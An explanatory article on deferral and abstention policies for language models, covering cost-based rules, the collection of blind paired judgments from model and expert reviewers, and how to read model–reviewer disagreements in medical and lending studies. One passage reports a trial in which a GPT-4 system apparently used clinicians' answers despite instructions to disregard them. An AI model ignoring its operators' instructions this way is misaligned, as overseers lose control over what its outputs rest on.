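# Learning when language models should abstain or defer to humans, using disagreements with expert reviewers

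## Abstaining, deferring, and the costs that decide between them

A large language model can reply to almost any question, but some of its replies are wrong. Research on abstention and deferral studies when a model should give no answer (abstain) or hand the question to a person (defer). Much of the mathematics is older than language models and comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. A more recent idea is to learn when to abstain or defer from experts who judge the same cases as the model, especially the cases where they disagree with it.

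A model *abstains* when it gives no answer and nobody else decides the case in its place. It *defers* when it passes the case to a human, whose decision then stands. Suppose a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a pharmacy's chat service whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The model behind the service can answer her. It can abstain, for instance by writing that it cannot help with this question, which leaves her to work out what to do. Or it can defer by sending the question to the pharmacist on duty, who then answers her. A reply such as "please ask your doctor" is abstention, since no doctor has received the question. The *deferral policy* is the rule that determines whether the model answers, abstains or defers in each case.

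Research on language models uses the word "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention methods and benchmarks, defines it as refusing to answer a query, but also includes "partial abstention", where the model declines but still offers a guess. The cost calculation below treats a hedged guess as an answer, because the patient can act on it and it can be wrong. According to the survey, a model might abstain because the question is ambiguous or beyond anyone's knowledge, because the model is too unsure of its own output, or because an answer may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. The calculation deals with errors, so it applies when the answer is unknown or the model is unsure. It does not settle whether to help with a dangerous request, since a correct answer may be harmful.

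### From rejected characters to deferred cases

The idea of a machine that may decline to decide goes back to the automatic reading of business documents. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. The text, as reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), describes reading numerals in magnetic ink, where worn printing and electrical noise could make one character resemble another. The recognizer either named the character or rejected it as ambiguous. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimum rejection rule and relates the error rate to the rejection rate.

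Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state Chow's rule. The machine calculates the probability of each class given what it has observed, and rejects if the largest probability falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and a rejection. Suppose an error costs 1, a rejection costs *d*, and the machine's best guess has probability *a* of being right. Guessing then costs 1 − *a* on average, so rejecting has the lower expected cost when *a* is below 1 − *d*. If a rejection costs 0.30, the machine should reject whenever it is less than 70% sure. With only two classes and a rejection cost of 0.5 or more, it should never reject, because its best guess is right at least half the time and so has an expected cost of at most 0.5.

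A clerk presumably reads each rejected check, but Chow's rule doesn't account for the clerk's skill and assigns the same penalty to every rejection. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) take that skill into account and call the result learning to defer. A model either predicts or passes the case to a decision-maker outside the designers' control. The goal is to minimize the loss of the whole system, which is the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the decision-maker's loss on the cases the model passes on. Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, because that constant can be folded into the rejection penalty to make the two objectives coincide.

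The rules lead to different decisions when a person is better at some cases than others, as people usually are. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detection model that is poor at recognizing non-pigmented melanoma. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, it may be better for the model to predict despite its uncertainty. When the doctor knows an illness well, the model should defer to the doctor even if it is only slightly unsure.

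Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer under rather favourable conditions, using two datasets. In one, the task was to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and in the other, it was to predict a measure of patients' other illnesses. In one scenario, they made the decision-maker unreliable for younger defendants and male patients by flipping its predictions for those groups with a probability of 30%. Models that had learned to defer passed on fewer cases from those groups, and more from the groups where the decision-maker was reliable, than models trained only to reject. On the defendants data, the best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model.

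However, the decision-makers were neural networks with some extra input, not humans. For the defendants, that input was whether the person had gone on to reoffend violently, which is part of the answer to be predicted. The experiments are good evidence that a policy can exploit a decision-maker whose reliability varies with a simple, visible trait such as age. They don't show whether the strengths and weaknesses of real experts are as easy to find.

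### The cost of each action

A deferral policy for a language model needs to be able both to abstain, as in Chow's work, and to defer, as in the work of Madras and colleagues. A *reviewer* is a human expert who judges the same cases as the model, to produce labels, to take deferred cases, or both. For a given case, let *a* be the model's chance of being right, *b* the reviewer's chance of being right, *c* the cost of a review and *d* the cost of abstaining. An error costs 1, whether the model or the reviewer makes it. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − *a*. Deferring has an expected cost of 1 − *b* + *c*, because the reviewer may also be wrong and the review costs *c* either way. Abstaining costs *d*. The policy picks the option with the lowest expected cost.

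Suppose *c* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.30, so the pharmacy considers twenty reviews as bad as one wrong answer, and ten unanswered questions as bad as three wrong answers. On the ibuprofen question, suppose the model has a 0.80 chance of being right and the pharmacist has a 0.95 chance. Another patient asks whether an unlabelled herbal tea from abroad is safe with warfarin. On this question the model has a 0.60 chance of being right, and the pharmacist, who does not know what is in the tea either, has a 0.62 chance.

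| Action | Expected cost | Ibuprofen (*a* = 0.80, *b* = 0.95) | Herbal tea (*a* = 0.60, *b* = 0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 − *a* | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Defer | 1 − *b* + *c* | **0.10** | 0.43 |
| Abstain | *d* | 0.30 | **0.30** |

So the policy defers the ibuprofen question to the pharmacist and abstains on the one about tea, even though the model is less confident about tea. Low confidence is a reason not to answer, but not enough by itself to defer. Whether to defer or abstain depends on whether the reviewer would do enough better to be worth the cost of asking. Chow's rule, with its threshold of 0.70, would have let the model answer the ibuprofen question at twice the cost of deferring.

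Deferring beats answering when *b* − *a* is greater than *c*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that with no charge for review, the best policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, include the charge, and their rule defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least *c*. Removing the expert's loss from their objective recovers Chow's setting. Abstaining beats answering when *a* is below 1 − *d*, and beats deferring when *b* is below 1 + *c* − *d*. With the pharmacy's numbers, the policy abstains only if the model's chance of being right is below 0.70 and the pharmacist's is below 0.75.

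In some settings, abstaining is not an option. A court, for example, must either grant or deny bail. Setting *d* above 1 removes abstention from the comparison, because answering costs at most 1, even when the answer is certain to be wrong. A policy that could not abstain would have to answer the tea question, at an expected cost of 0.40, because the pharmacist's advantage of 0.02 is less than the 0.05 cost of the review.

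None of the formulas include the cost of running the model. If the model answers before the policy chooses an action, that cost is the same whichever action follows. It would matter if the policy could send a question to a person without running the model first. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, distinguish the two arrangements for systems that choose among several models. Their loss is 1 for a wrong prediction plus the cost of the models used. A router picks one model at the outset, so the system pays only for that model, while a cascade tries one model after another and the costs add up.

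The values of *c* and *d* are judgments about what matters, and a single number for each leaves out a lot. A patient who gets no reply at midnight may take the ibuprofen anyway, so the cost of abstaining includes the results of whatever people do without an answer. A wrong "yes" about ibuprofen could lead to a bleed, which is worse than the sore knee left by a wrong "no". Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows for such differences by letting the cost of deferring depend on the case, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The best choice is often not very sensitive to the exact values. For the tea question, it is to abstain at any *d* below 0.40. For the ibuprofen question, with *d* at 0.30, deferring remains the best choice until a review costs 0.15, three times the assumed figure.

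### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the model answers itself. If the chat service receives 1,000 questions, answers 700, passes 200 to pharmacists and abstains on 100, its coverage is 70%. Coverage is useful when nobody is willing to assign a cost to abstention. Chow offered an alternative to assigning one in 1957, which was to find the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Mozannar and Sontag describe the same approach under its present name, selective classification, which limits the probability of rejection instead of using a cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) discusses another model without a reject cost, which guarantees a level of selective risk, the average loss on the cases that the classifier answers. With that guarantee, the operator would want coverage to be as high as possible.

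Hellman and Raviv give a bound relating coverage to accuracy under Chow's rule. Every rejected case has a chance of error greater than 1 minus the threshold, so the rejected share is at most the error rate the model would have if it answered everything, divided by 1 minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, a model that would be wrong on 6% of all questions rejects at most 20% of them, so its coverage is at least 80%. The bound holds if the probabilities are correct. It does not carry over to a policy that can defer, which may hand over questions on which the model is fairly confident (ibuprofen, at 0.80) because a reviewer would do better still.

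Even with a coverage target, dividing the remaining cases between abstention and review requires knowing the reviewer's accuracy and the two costs.

### Four outcomes for every case

A case with a model's answer, a reviewer's answer, and a known correct answer falls into one of four groups. The table gives the cost each action would have had, with *c* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.30 as before.

| Outcome | Answer | Defer | Abstain | Cheapest in hindsight |
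|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Answer |
| Only the model right | 0 | 1.05 | 0.30 | Answer |
| Only the reviewer right | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Defer |
| Both wrong | 1 | 1.05 | 0.30 | Abstain |

Deferring helps in only one of the rows, where the model is wrong and the reviewer is right. When both are right, the review is a small waste. When both are wrong, it adds a fee, and the reviewer either repeats the model's error or makes a different one.

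The table also shows why disagreements are informative. The model's accuracy, *a*, is the share of cases that both get right plus the share that only the model gets right. The reviewer's accuracy, *b*, is the share that both get right plus the share that only the reviewer gets right. The cases that both get right cancel, so the reviewer's advantage, *b* − *a*, is the share that only the reviewer gets right minus the share that only the model gets right. Cases that only one of them gets right are all *model–reviewer disagreements*, which are cases where the two give answers that are not equivalent. In free text, the two can also disagree by being wrong in different ways, which can't happen in a yes-or-no task.

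However, the two accuracies do not determine how many cases fall in each row. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 questions and the pharmacist on 95. There might be 75 questions that both get right, 20 that only the pharmacist gets right, 5 that only the model gets right, and none that both get wrong. Or the counts might be 80, 15, 0 and 5. The pharmacist's advantage is 15 questions either way, but in the second case the service should have abstained on the 5 questions that both got wrong. If those are yes-or-no questions, the model and the pharmacist gave the same wrong answer to each, so someone who looked only at disagreements would never find them.

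### Why the policy needs labels

Nobody observes *a* or *b* directly. The model is either right or wrong on any one question, so a chance of 0.80 describes questions like it. The model's stated confidence is an estimate of *a* and may be a bad one. The policy has even less information about *b*, since it must predict how the reviewer will do before the reviewer has seen the case. Both estimates have to come from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag assume a training set in which each entry holds the input, the correct answer and the expert's answer, and various loss functions can be used to train a policy on such a set. Madras and colleagues add that the decisions need not all come from the person who will later take the deferred cases, but could be sampled from many people, on the assumption that experts tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

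Estimating *b* is harder when the reviewer has *side information*, facts about a case that the model does not have. The pharmacist may be able to check the patient's kidney function in her record, while privacy rules keep the record from the model. In the patient data of Madras and colleagues, the simulated decision-maker saw the patient's main diagnosis group, which the model did not, and made errors on 16% of cases, compared with 21% for the model. The policy can use only what the model sees, so it has to learn which kinds of questions the reviewer's extra information tends to help with, and *b* is an average over all the patients whose questions look alike. Mozannar and Sontag regard this as the hard part of the task, and it persists even with plenty of data and a large model. It is also a reason to keep deferring some questions however capable the model becomes, because the answer may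 depend on a kidney test that the model has not seen.

The last ingredient is the *reference label*, the answer that counts as correct in training or testing. It may be a later outcome, a panel's verdict or a single reviewer's judgment. Anyone could label the printed numerals by looking at the check, but the outcome for the patient on warfarin may arrive weeks later or not at all, so operators ask reviewers for the label too. Reviewers' answers are then used both to estimate their accuracy and as the standard for measuring it. If one pharmacist's answer is used for both, the pharmacist always agrees with the reference label, and *b* comes out as 1 on every question. Deferring then appears to cost just 0.05, so the policy never abstains. It would send the question about the herbal tea to the pharmacist, although the actual expected cost of deferring is 0.43 and abstaining would have cost 0.30.

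## Collecting paired judgments from the model and the reviewers

To escape that circle, the pharmacy needs reference labels that do not come from the pharmacist whose accuracy it wants to measure. It also needs her to answer for herself instead of reacting to what the model wrote. Both depend on how the pharmacy collects its data, and neither is easy to fix afterwards. Suppose it wants 1,000 questions, each with an answer from the model and one from a pharmacist. It could go about it like this:

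1. Draw the questions at random from those that patients send. A collection of hard or interesting questions would make the model, and perhaps the pharmacists, look worse than they are. The pharmacy can still oversample a rare topic such as herbal remedies if it records each question's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.
2. Save the model's answer before a pharmacist sees the question, along with the model's version, instructions and stated confidence. A language model may answer the same question differently tomorrow, so an answer regenerated later may not be the one that the pharmacist disagreed with.
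3. Give the question to a pharmacist without the model's answer, so that the model's errors do not find their way into hers. Show her the patient's record as it stood when the question arrived, since a later version may reveal how things turned out.
4. Decide whether the two answers are equivalent. Without a rule for this, differences in wording pass for disagreements.
5. Send a random 200 of the questions to a second pharmacist, who sees neither of the earlier answers. This guards against mistaking one person's habits for the standard of the profession.
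6. Where possible, ask a panel to settle the correct answer, or wait for an outcome such as a bleed. Otherwise the pharmacy would be grading the first pharmacist against herself. The panel should not know which answer came from the model.

Ordinary operations rarely produce such data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fraud detection, where analysts might review only the 5% of purchases that are hardest for the model. Their decisions are evidence of how well they handle hard purchases, but not easy ones. Similarly, a deferral system already in use cannot supply the data needed to update it, because no human judged the cases it did not defer.

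### Keeping the two answers independent

Reviewers ought to work faster if they can check the model's answer instead of starting from nothing. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured how seeing an AI system's answer affects experts' judgments. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 microscope images, first unaided and then, after a two-week gap, with the system's prediction on the screen. The predictions came from a real system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, the threshold for a DNA test, as the reference value.

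The experts' estimates were closer to the reference values with the AI than without it. But in about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. The rate among wrong predictions must be higher, since the 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. Some of these changes may not be due to the AI, though, because the experts never repeated the task unaided, and someone whose first estimate was near the 25% cutoff might have crossed it the second time anyway.

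Rosbach and colleagues also modelled the final estimate, *F*, as a weighted average of the expert's own first estimate, *I*, and the AI's prediction, *A*:

*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

The prediction had nearly as much influence as the expert's own estimate, and its influence was greater under time pressure. Subtracting *A* from both sides gives *F* − *A* = (1 − *w*)(*I* − *A*), so when *w* is one half, the recorded gap between expert and model is half the real one. For example, if the AI gives an image 40% and the expert would have said 20%, the expert writes down 30%, and the two now agree that the sample is above the threshold.

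The disagreements lost this way include the most valuable ones, where the reviewer was right and the model was wrong. If the pharmacist who was right on 95 of 100 questions had seen the model's answers and been swayed by 5 of its errors, her measured advantage over the model would have fallen from 15 points to 10, and a policy trained on her answers would defer too little.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being swayed by a model's wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% and 19.8% of the time. The researchers had made the first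 ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the drop may be larger than in daily practice. Training may not fully protect reviewers either. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of instruction in AI, could consult GPT-4o about made-up cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower. It seems safer to hide the model's answer from reviewers than to warn them about it.

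The model also needs to answer without seeing the reviewer's judgment. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a GPT-4 system that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers in with the case, and the system had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each arm, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first and 3% when the model did. The researchers made this comparison after the fact and the sample is small, but the gap suggests that the model used the clinicians' answers despite its instructions.

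The trial also suggests a way to collect blind answers without denying reviewers the model's help. Clinicians who went first gave an answer, then saw the model's and could revise their own. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. A pharmacy that worked this way would record the first answer as data and use the revised one for the patient.

### When two answers count as the same

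Yes-or-no answers are easy to compare, but free-text answers can be worded differently and still agree. If the model writes "avoid ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin" and the pharmacist writes "no, try acetaminophen", the answers are equivalent for the patient's question because both tell her not to take ibuprofen. "Yes" and "yes, but for two days at most" are not equivalent if the limit matters. One practical method is to reduce each answer to the action it recommends (take it, don't take it, take it under certain conditions, can't say) and compare those. The pharmacy should write down the categories before anyone sees the answers, or its staff may adjust them to fit.

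Because most pairs agree, even a small error rate in judging whether two answers match can create many false disagreements. If 900 of the 1,000 pairs are equivalent and the judge wrongly marks 5% of them as different, the data will contain 45 false disagreements alongside the 100 real ones. Another language model can do the judging cheaply, for example by checking whether each answer implies the other, but people should check a sample of its verdicts.

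Some researchers grade each answer separately instead of comparing the two answers directly. Everett and colleagues had two physicians score every response on a 19-point scale without knowing whether a clinician or the AI had written it. The most accurate final diagnosis earned two points, and a plausible or insufficiently specific one earned one. The two physicians' scores were closely correlated (0.91). Such scores are useful as reference labels, but they don't establish that two answers are equivalent, because two different diagnoses can each earn one point.

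For code, the usual check is to run both programs on the same inputs. If the task allows only one correct output, a single difference proves that the programs are not equivalent, but even a thousand matching outputs do not prove that they are, since the programs may differ on an untested input, such as an empty file. Comparing outputs also misses differences in speed and security.

Judgments are harder to pair when the model is an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by using tools. Two agents may issue the same refund through different menus, so comparing their results makes more sense than comparing their clicks. But once an agent has done something the reviewer would not have done, the two face different situations, and their later steps are no longer comparable. The reviewer therefore has to say what she would do from the point the agent has reached.

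Robotics researchers met this problem earlier. A program that learns to drive by copying an expert makes small errors, which take it into situations the expert never demonstrated. In DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), the expert labels the situations the learner gets into. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) added what amounts to a deferral policy, in a method called SafeDAgger. One neural network steered a simulated car from camera images, while another learned to predict whether the first network's action would differ from a reference driver's by more than a set threshold. When it predicted such a difference, the reference driver took over, and only those moments went into the next round of training. SafeDAgger needed fewer labels from the reference driver than DAgger did. But the reference driver was a program with access to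 the simulator's internal data, and the method treated its actions as correct.

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied agents trained in a simulator that lacked some feature of the real environment, so they could not tell certain safe situations from dangerous ones. An overseer either demonstrated the task or watched the agent and corrected it. A demonstration that differs from the agent's behaviour is weak evidence of an error, since both actions may be acceptable, while a correction means that the overseer objected to what the agent was doing. Ramakrishnan and colleagues treated both kinds of feedback as noisy labels and trained a model to predict blind spots in situations the overseer had not judged. In two simple video games, the model predicted blind spots better than the baseline methods did, and it could be used to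 decide when to ask the overseer for help.

### Why agreements belong in the data

When the overseer in those games made no correction, that was informative, because the overseer was watching. An organization's override log, the record of occasions when staff changed or rejected the model's output, is less informative. The absence of an override may mean that a pharmacist checked the answer and agreed, that she skimmed it, or that nobody opened it. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of questions, and the pharmacists check 30% of its answers at random and correct every error they find. The log will show overrides on 3% of questions, and counting the other 97% as correct would put the error rate at less than a third of its true value. The log also omits errors that a pharmacist would have caught if she had answered without seeing the model's reply. It is an easy place to find examples, but not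 a sound basis for estimating rates.

Discarding agreements causes similar trouble even when the reviewers answer blind. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 questions are about common painkillers and 50 are about herbal remedies, and the model and the pharmacist disagree on 30 of the painkiller questions and 20 of the herbal ones. A file of disagreements would contain more painkiller questions than herbal ones, even though the disagreement rate is only 5% for painkillers and 40% for herbal remedies. Without the agreements, nobody can calculate those rates, and the policy has few examples of questions that the model can safely answer.

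A later audit will also need the agreements to find *shared errors*, the cases that both the model and the reviewers get wrong. If the panel has little time, it can examine all 100 disagreements and a random 90 of the 900 agreements, and count each of the 90 ten times so that they represent all 900.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Waiting for outcomes does not always remove the need for a panel, because many outcomes can be observed only after certain decisions. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives the example of lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant will default only if it approves the loan. Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the 600 default. If 100 of the 400 rejected applicants would also have defaulted, the default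 rate is 5% among approved applicants and 13% among all applicants. A model that predicted repayment for everyone would appear to be wrong 5% of the time when the true figure is 13%, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

The missing outcomes affect some disagreements more than others. When an officer approves a loan that the model would reject, the bank eventually finds out which was right, but when the officer rejects a loan that the model would approve, it never does. The bank can therefore use outcomes to identify officers who are too lenient, but not those who are too strict. Similarly, if the patient follows the pharmacist's advice not to take ibuprofen, nobody learns whether it would have caused a bleed.

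Chen and colleagues use differences between decision-makers. Suppose the bank assigns applicants to two officers at random. Out of every 100 applicants, the lenient officer approves 90, of whom 9 default, and the strict officer approves 60, of whom 5 default. Based on the lenient officer's figures, the default rate for all applicants is between 9%, if none of the 10 rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 19%, if all would have. The strict officer's figures give a range of 5% to 45%. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the narrower range holds for both.

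An exact figure requires the further assumption that the officers' difference in leniency is unrelated to how risky an applicant is. Under that assumption, the lenient officer's 30 additional approvals and 4 additional defaults per 100 applicants suggest a default rate of 13% for everyone. The assumption is doubtful, because officers try to turn down the riskiest applicants. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions behind exact figures too strong, and also derive ranges. They mention another approach, from De-Arteaga and colleagues, which fills in a bad outcome wherever several decision-makers consistently reject a case. This treats the consensus as correct even when all of them are mistaken.

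Doctors also act on facts missing from hospital records, such as a patient's lifestyle. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) uses a toy example to show how this can distort a policy learned from such records. In hospital terms, half of the patients improve by 2 points with a treatment and not at all without it, while the other half improve by 1 point without it and not at all with it. The records don't distinguish the two groups, but the doctors often can, and they treat 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Treated patients improve by 1.6 points on average, and patients overall by 1.2. A policy learned without accounting for the missing facts would treat everyone and stop consulting the doctors, although treating everyone yields an average improvement of only 1 point. Gao and Yin's method assumes a limit on how strongly the missing facts influenced past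 decisions, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result within that limit. In the example, it leaves the decision to the doctors.

### Making the most of scarce expert time

Even 1,000 blind answers may be more than busy pharmacists can give. One solution is to collect experts' answers for some of the cases and predict how the experts would do on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag tried this in 2020 with 50,000 small photographs that had reference labels but no expert answers, and 5,000 that had both. The expert was a simulated average crowdworker who was right about 95.2% of the time. They trained a model on the 5,000 photographs to predict whether the expert would be wrong, used its predictions for the other 50,000, and trained a deferral system on the whole set. Their training method requires only whether the expert is wrong, which is easier to predict than the expert's answer.

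The system and the expert together were right 96.3% of the time. A simpler method, which trained the classifier without regard to the expert and then compared their confidence, reached 95.1%. But the more accurate system classified only 52% of the photographs without the expert, compared with 79% for the simpler one. At the pharmacy's review cost of 0.05, the additional reviews would have cost slightly more than the errors they prevented, although neither system was trained with that cost.

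Mozannar and Sontag chose at random which photographs would have expert answers. Leitão and colleagues point out that the method fails when the cases with expert answers differ systematically from the rest, as they do if analysts have reviewed only purchases on which the model was unsure. Several thousand expert answers are also hard to get in most professions.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, need far fewer labels per expert because they train one model on several experts together. The model summarizes an expert from a few of their past decisions and the correct answers, then uses the summary to predict whether the expert will be right on a new image. These predictions are used as labels to train the deferral system. In tests with ten simulated experts and three sets of images, about 50 labels per expert closed most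 of the gap to a system with every expert's label for every image. On one set, with 100 labels per expert, the combined accuracy was about 89%, compared with 76% for the classifier alone and 82% for the experts. The system could also adapt to an expert it had not been trained on, given 50 of that expert's past decisions.

However, these experts were unusually easy to learn about. On the two sets with ten image classes, each expert was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two, so one or two examples per class reveal the whole pattern. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on this kind of consistency and that noise in the first few labels can do disproportionate harm. A pharmacist who is right on 62% of questions like the one about herbal tea does not have that consistency. Fifty answers spread over ten topics leave five per topic, and four right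 out of five is compatible with a true accuracy from about 28% to 99%. The method also needs the correct answer to every training case, so it saves experts' time only if the reference labels come from somewhere else.

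## When a model–reviewer disagreement shows that the model is wrong

Once the pharmacy has paired answers, it can count how often the model and the pharmacists disagree. Counting every disagreement as a model error would assume that the pharmacists are always right. The gain from deferring, *b* − *a*, is the chance that only the pharmacist is right minus the chance that only the model is right. In a yes-or-no task, the disagreement rate is the sum of these two chances, so it cannot show on its own whether deferring helps.

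Suppose the model and the pharmacists disagree on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the pharmacists are right on 170 of the 200, sending them all 1,000 questions would prevent 170 errors and introduce 30, a net gain of 140 correct answers. If they are right on 110, the net gain is only 20. With a review cost of 0.05 errors per question, the net gain must exceed 50 to justify deferring every question, which it does in the first case but not in the second. The pharmacists would have to be right on 125 of the disagreements for the gain to equal the review cost.

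For a kind of question with disagreement rate *D*, of which reviewers win a share *w*, the gain is:

*b* − *a* = *D*(2*w* − 1)

The policy can't limit the pharmacists' work to the 200 disputed questions, because nobody knows which ones those are until a pharmacist has answered. It can only predict from the question how likely a disagreement is and whose answer would win. With free-text answers, some disagreements have no winner. If the pharmacists' answer wins on 100 of the 200 questions, the model's wins on 40 and neither wins on the other 60, the net gain from deferring on all 200 is 100 − 40 = 60.

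### How the balance shifts as models improve

How often the reviewer is right in a disagreement depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the model is right with probability *a*, the reviewer is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. Then the probability that only the reviewer is right is *b*(1 − *a*), and the probability that only the model is right is *a*(1 − *b*). The table shows the results in a yes-or-no task for a reviewer who is right 90% of the time.

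| Model's accuracy (*a*) | Only the reviewer right | Only the model right | Disagreement rate | Share reviewers win | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.270 | 0.070 | 34.0% | 79% | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 18.0% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.027 | 0.097 | 12.4% | 22% | −0.07 |

When the weakest model disagrees with a reviewer, that is fairly good evidence that the model is wrong, but when the strongest model disagrees, the reviewer is more likely to be the one who is wrong. This change is hard to see from the disagreement rate, because even a perfect model would disagree with the reviewer on the 10% of cases that the reviewer gets wrong. Counting every disagreement as a model error would put the strongest model's error rate at 12.4%, about four times the true figure.

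Real errors are rarely independent. If the model and the reviewer tend to get the same questions wrong, they disagree less often, but the gain from deferring stays the same, so the disagreements become more one-sided. Suppose the model with an accuracy of 0.97 and the reviewer are both wrong on 2% of questions, instead of the 0.3% that independence implies. The disagreement rate then falls to 9%, and the reviewer is right in only one disagreement in nine.

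A single model can also be in the first row of the table for some questions and the last row for others. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, combined the answers of four language models, including GPT-4, on whether a text was factually consistent with its source, and compared the combined answers with the existing labels in four datasets. Two of the researchers then judged every example on which the models and the label differed, without seeing either answer. Their published rates imply that the models and the labels differed on 182 of 640 examples (28%) and that the models were right on 84 of those (46%). The labels were right on the other 98, so they were more accurate overall by only 14 examples, or about 2 percentage points.

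The share of disagreements in which the model was right ranged from 28% in a dataset of paraphrases to 62% in one of dialogues, and it rose with the models' confidence. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they contradicted were wrong. These models are now old, and current ones would presumably be right more often. A policy trained to defer wherever it expects a disagreement would defer on some of the questions that the model answers most reliably.

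### Who wins in medicine

In medical studies, whether the AI or the physician does better depends heavily on the task. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic. An AI system, which was not a language model, questioned patients by chat and suggested a diagnosis and treatment. A physician then saw the patient by video and decided. The two differed in 199 visits (43%). Experienced physicians scored both sides' decisions in all of those visits and in a random 85 of the others. When the results were weighted to represent all 461 visits, the AI's recommendation scored higher in 20.8% and the physician's in 11.3%, a 9.5-point lead for the AI.

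Several features of the study make that margin less reliable. The adjudicators knew which recommendation came from the AI, and employees of the company that built it took part in the adjudication. The sample left out 133 visits in which the AI had withheld its recommendations because its confidence was low. The physicians could have scrolled down to see the AI's suggestions before deciding, and nobody knows how often they did. They also had extra information from the video visit, and were better than the AI at adapting when new facts came up. At least a quarter of the disagreements ended in a tie, because any difference in diagnosis, prescription, tests or referral counted as a disagreement.

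An image classifier had a clearer advantage in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing its suggestion. Their first diagnosis differed from the classifier's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to its diagnosis in 395 of those, and 379 of the switches were correct, so the classifier was right in at least 76% of the disagreements. The clinicians' first diagnosis was right in at most 46 (9%), including 13 where they abandoned it and up to 33 where they kept it.

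By contrast, the human experts were more accurate than the AI in *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a study of archived images of a nerve block in heart-surgery patients. The anaesthesiologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy in each category) of 76.9% to 91.9%, compared with 44.6% to 66.9% for the AI configurations, which included GPT-5.5 and Grok. So a disagreement here is good evidence of a model error, though perhaps not as good as it looks from these figures, because the senior expert who set the reference labels had seen the other experts' answers and agreed with their majority in all 115 treated cases.

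Reviewers sometimes record a disagreement when their decision actually matches the model's. *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience* gives reasons for 1,265 apparent differences between physicians and an AI system over breast cancer treatment. In 21.9% of them, the physician had misjudged whether the two decisions matched. Another 10.0% arose because the physician had missed or misread important information. The remaining 68.1% were differences in treatment strategy, which do not necessarily mean that either side was wrong.

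The pharmacy therefore needs to measure how often its own reviewers are right when they disagree with the model, and the panel should judge this on a random sample of disagreements. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which presents an index of how exposed occupations are to AI, three language models and four people chose between the index's label for a task and a benchmark's label. Instead of sampling at random, the researchers favoured cases where their own label had a visible advantage, and they acknowledge that the results therefore can't be generalized to all disagreements. They think a sound comparison would sample disputed tasks at random, swap the order of the two labels between rounds, and use annotators with experience in the occupations.

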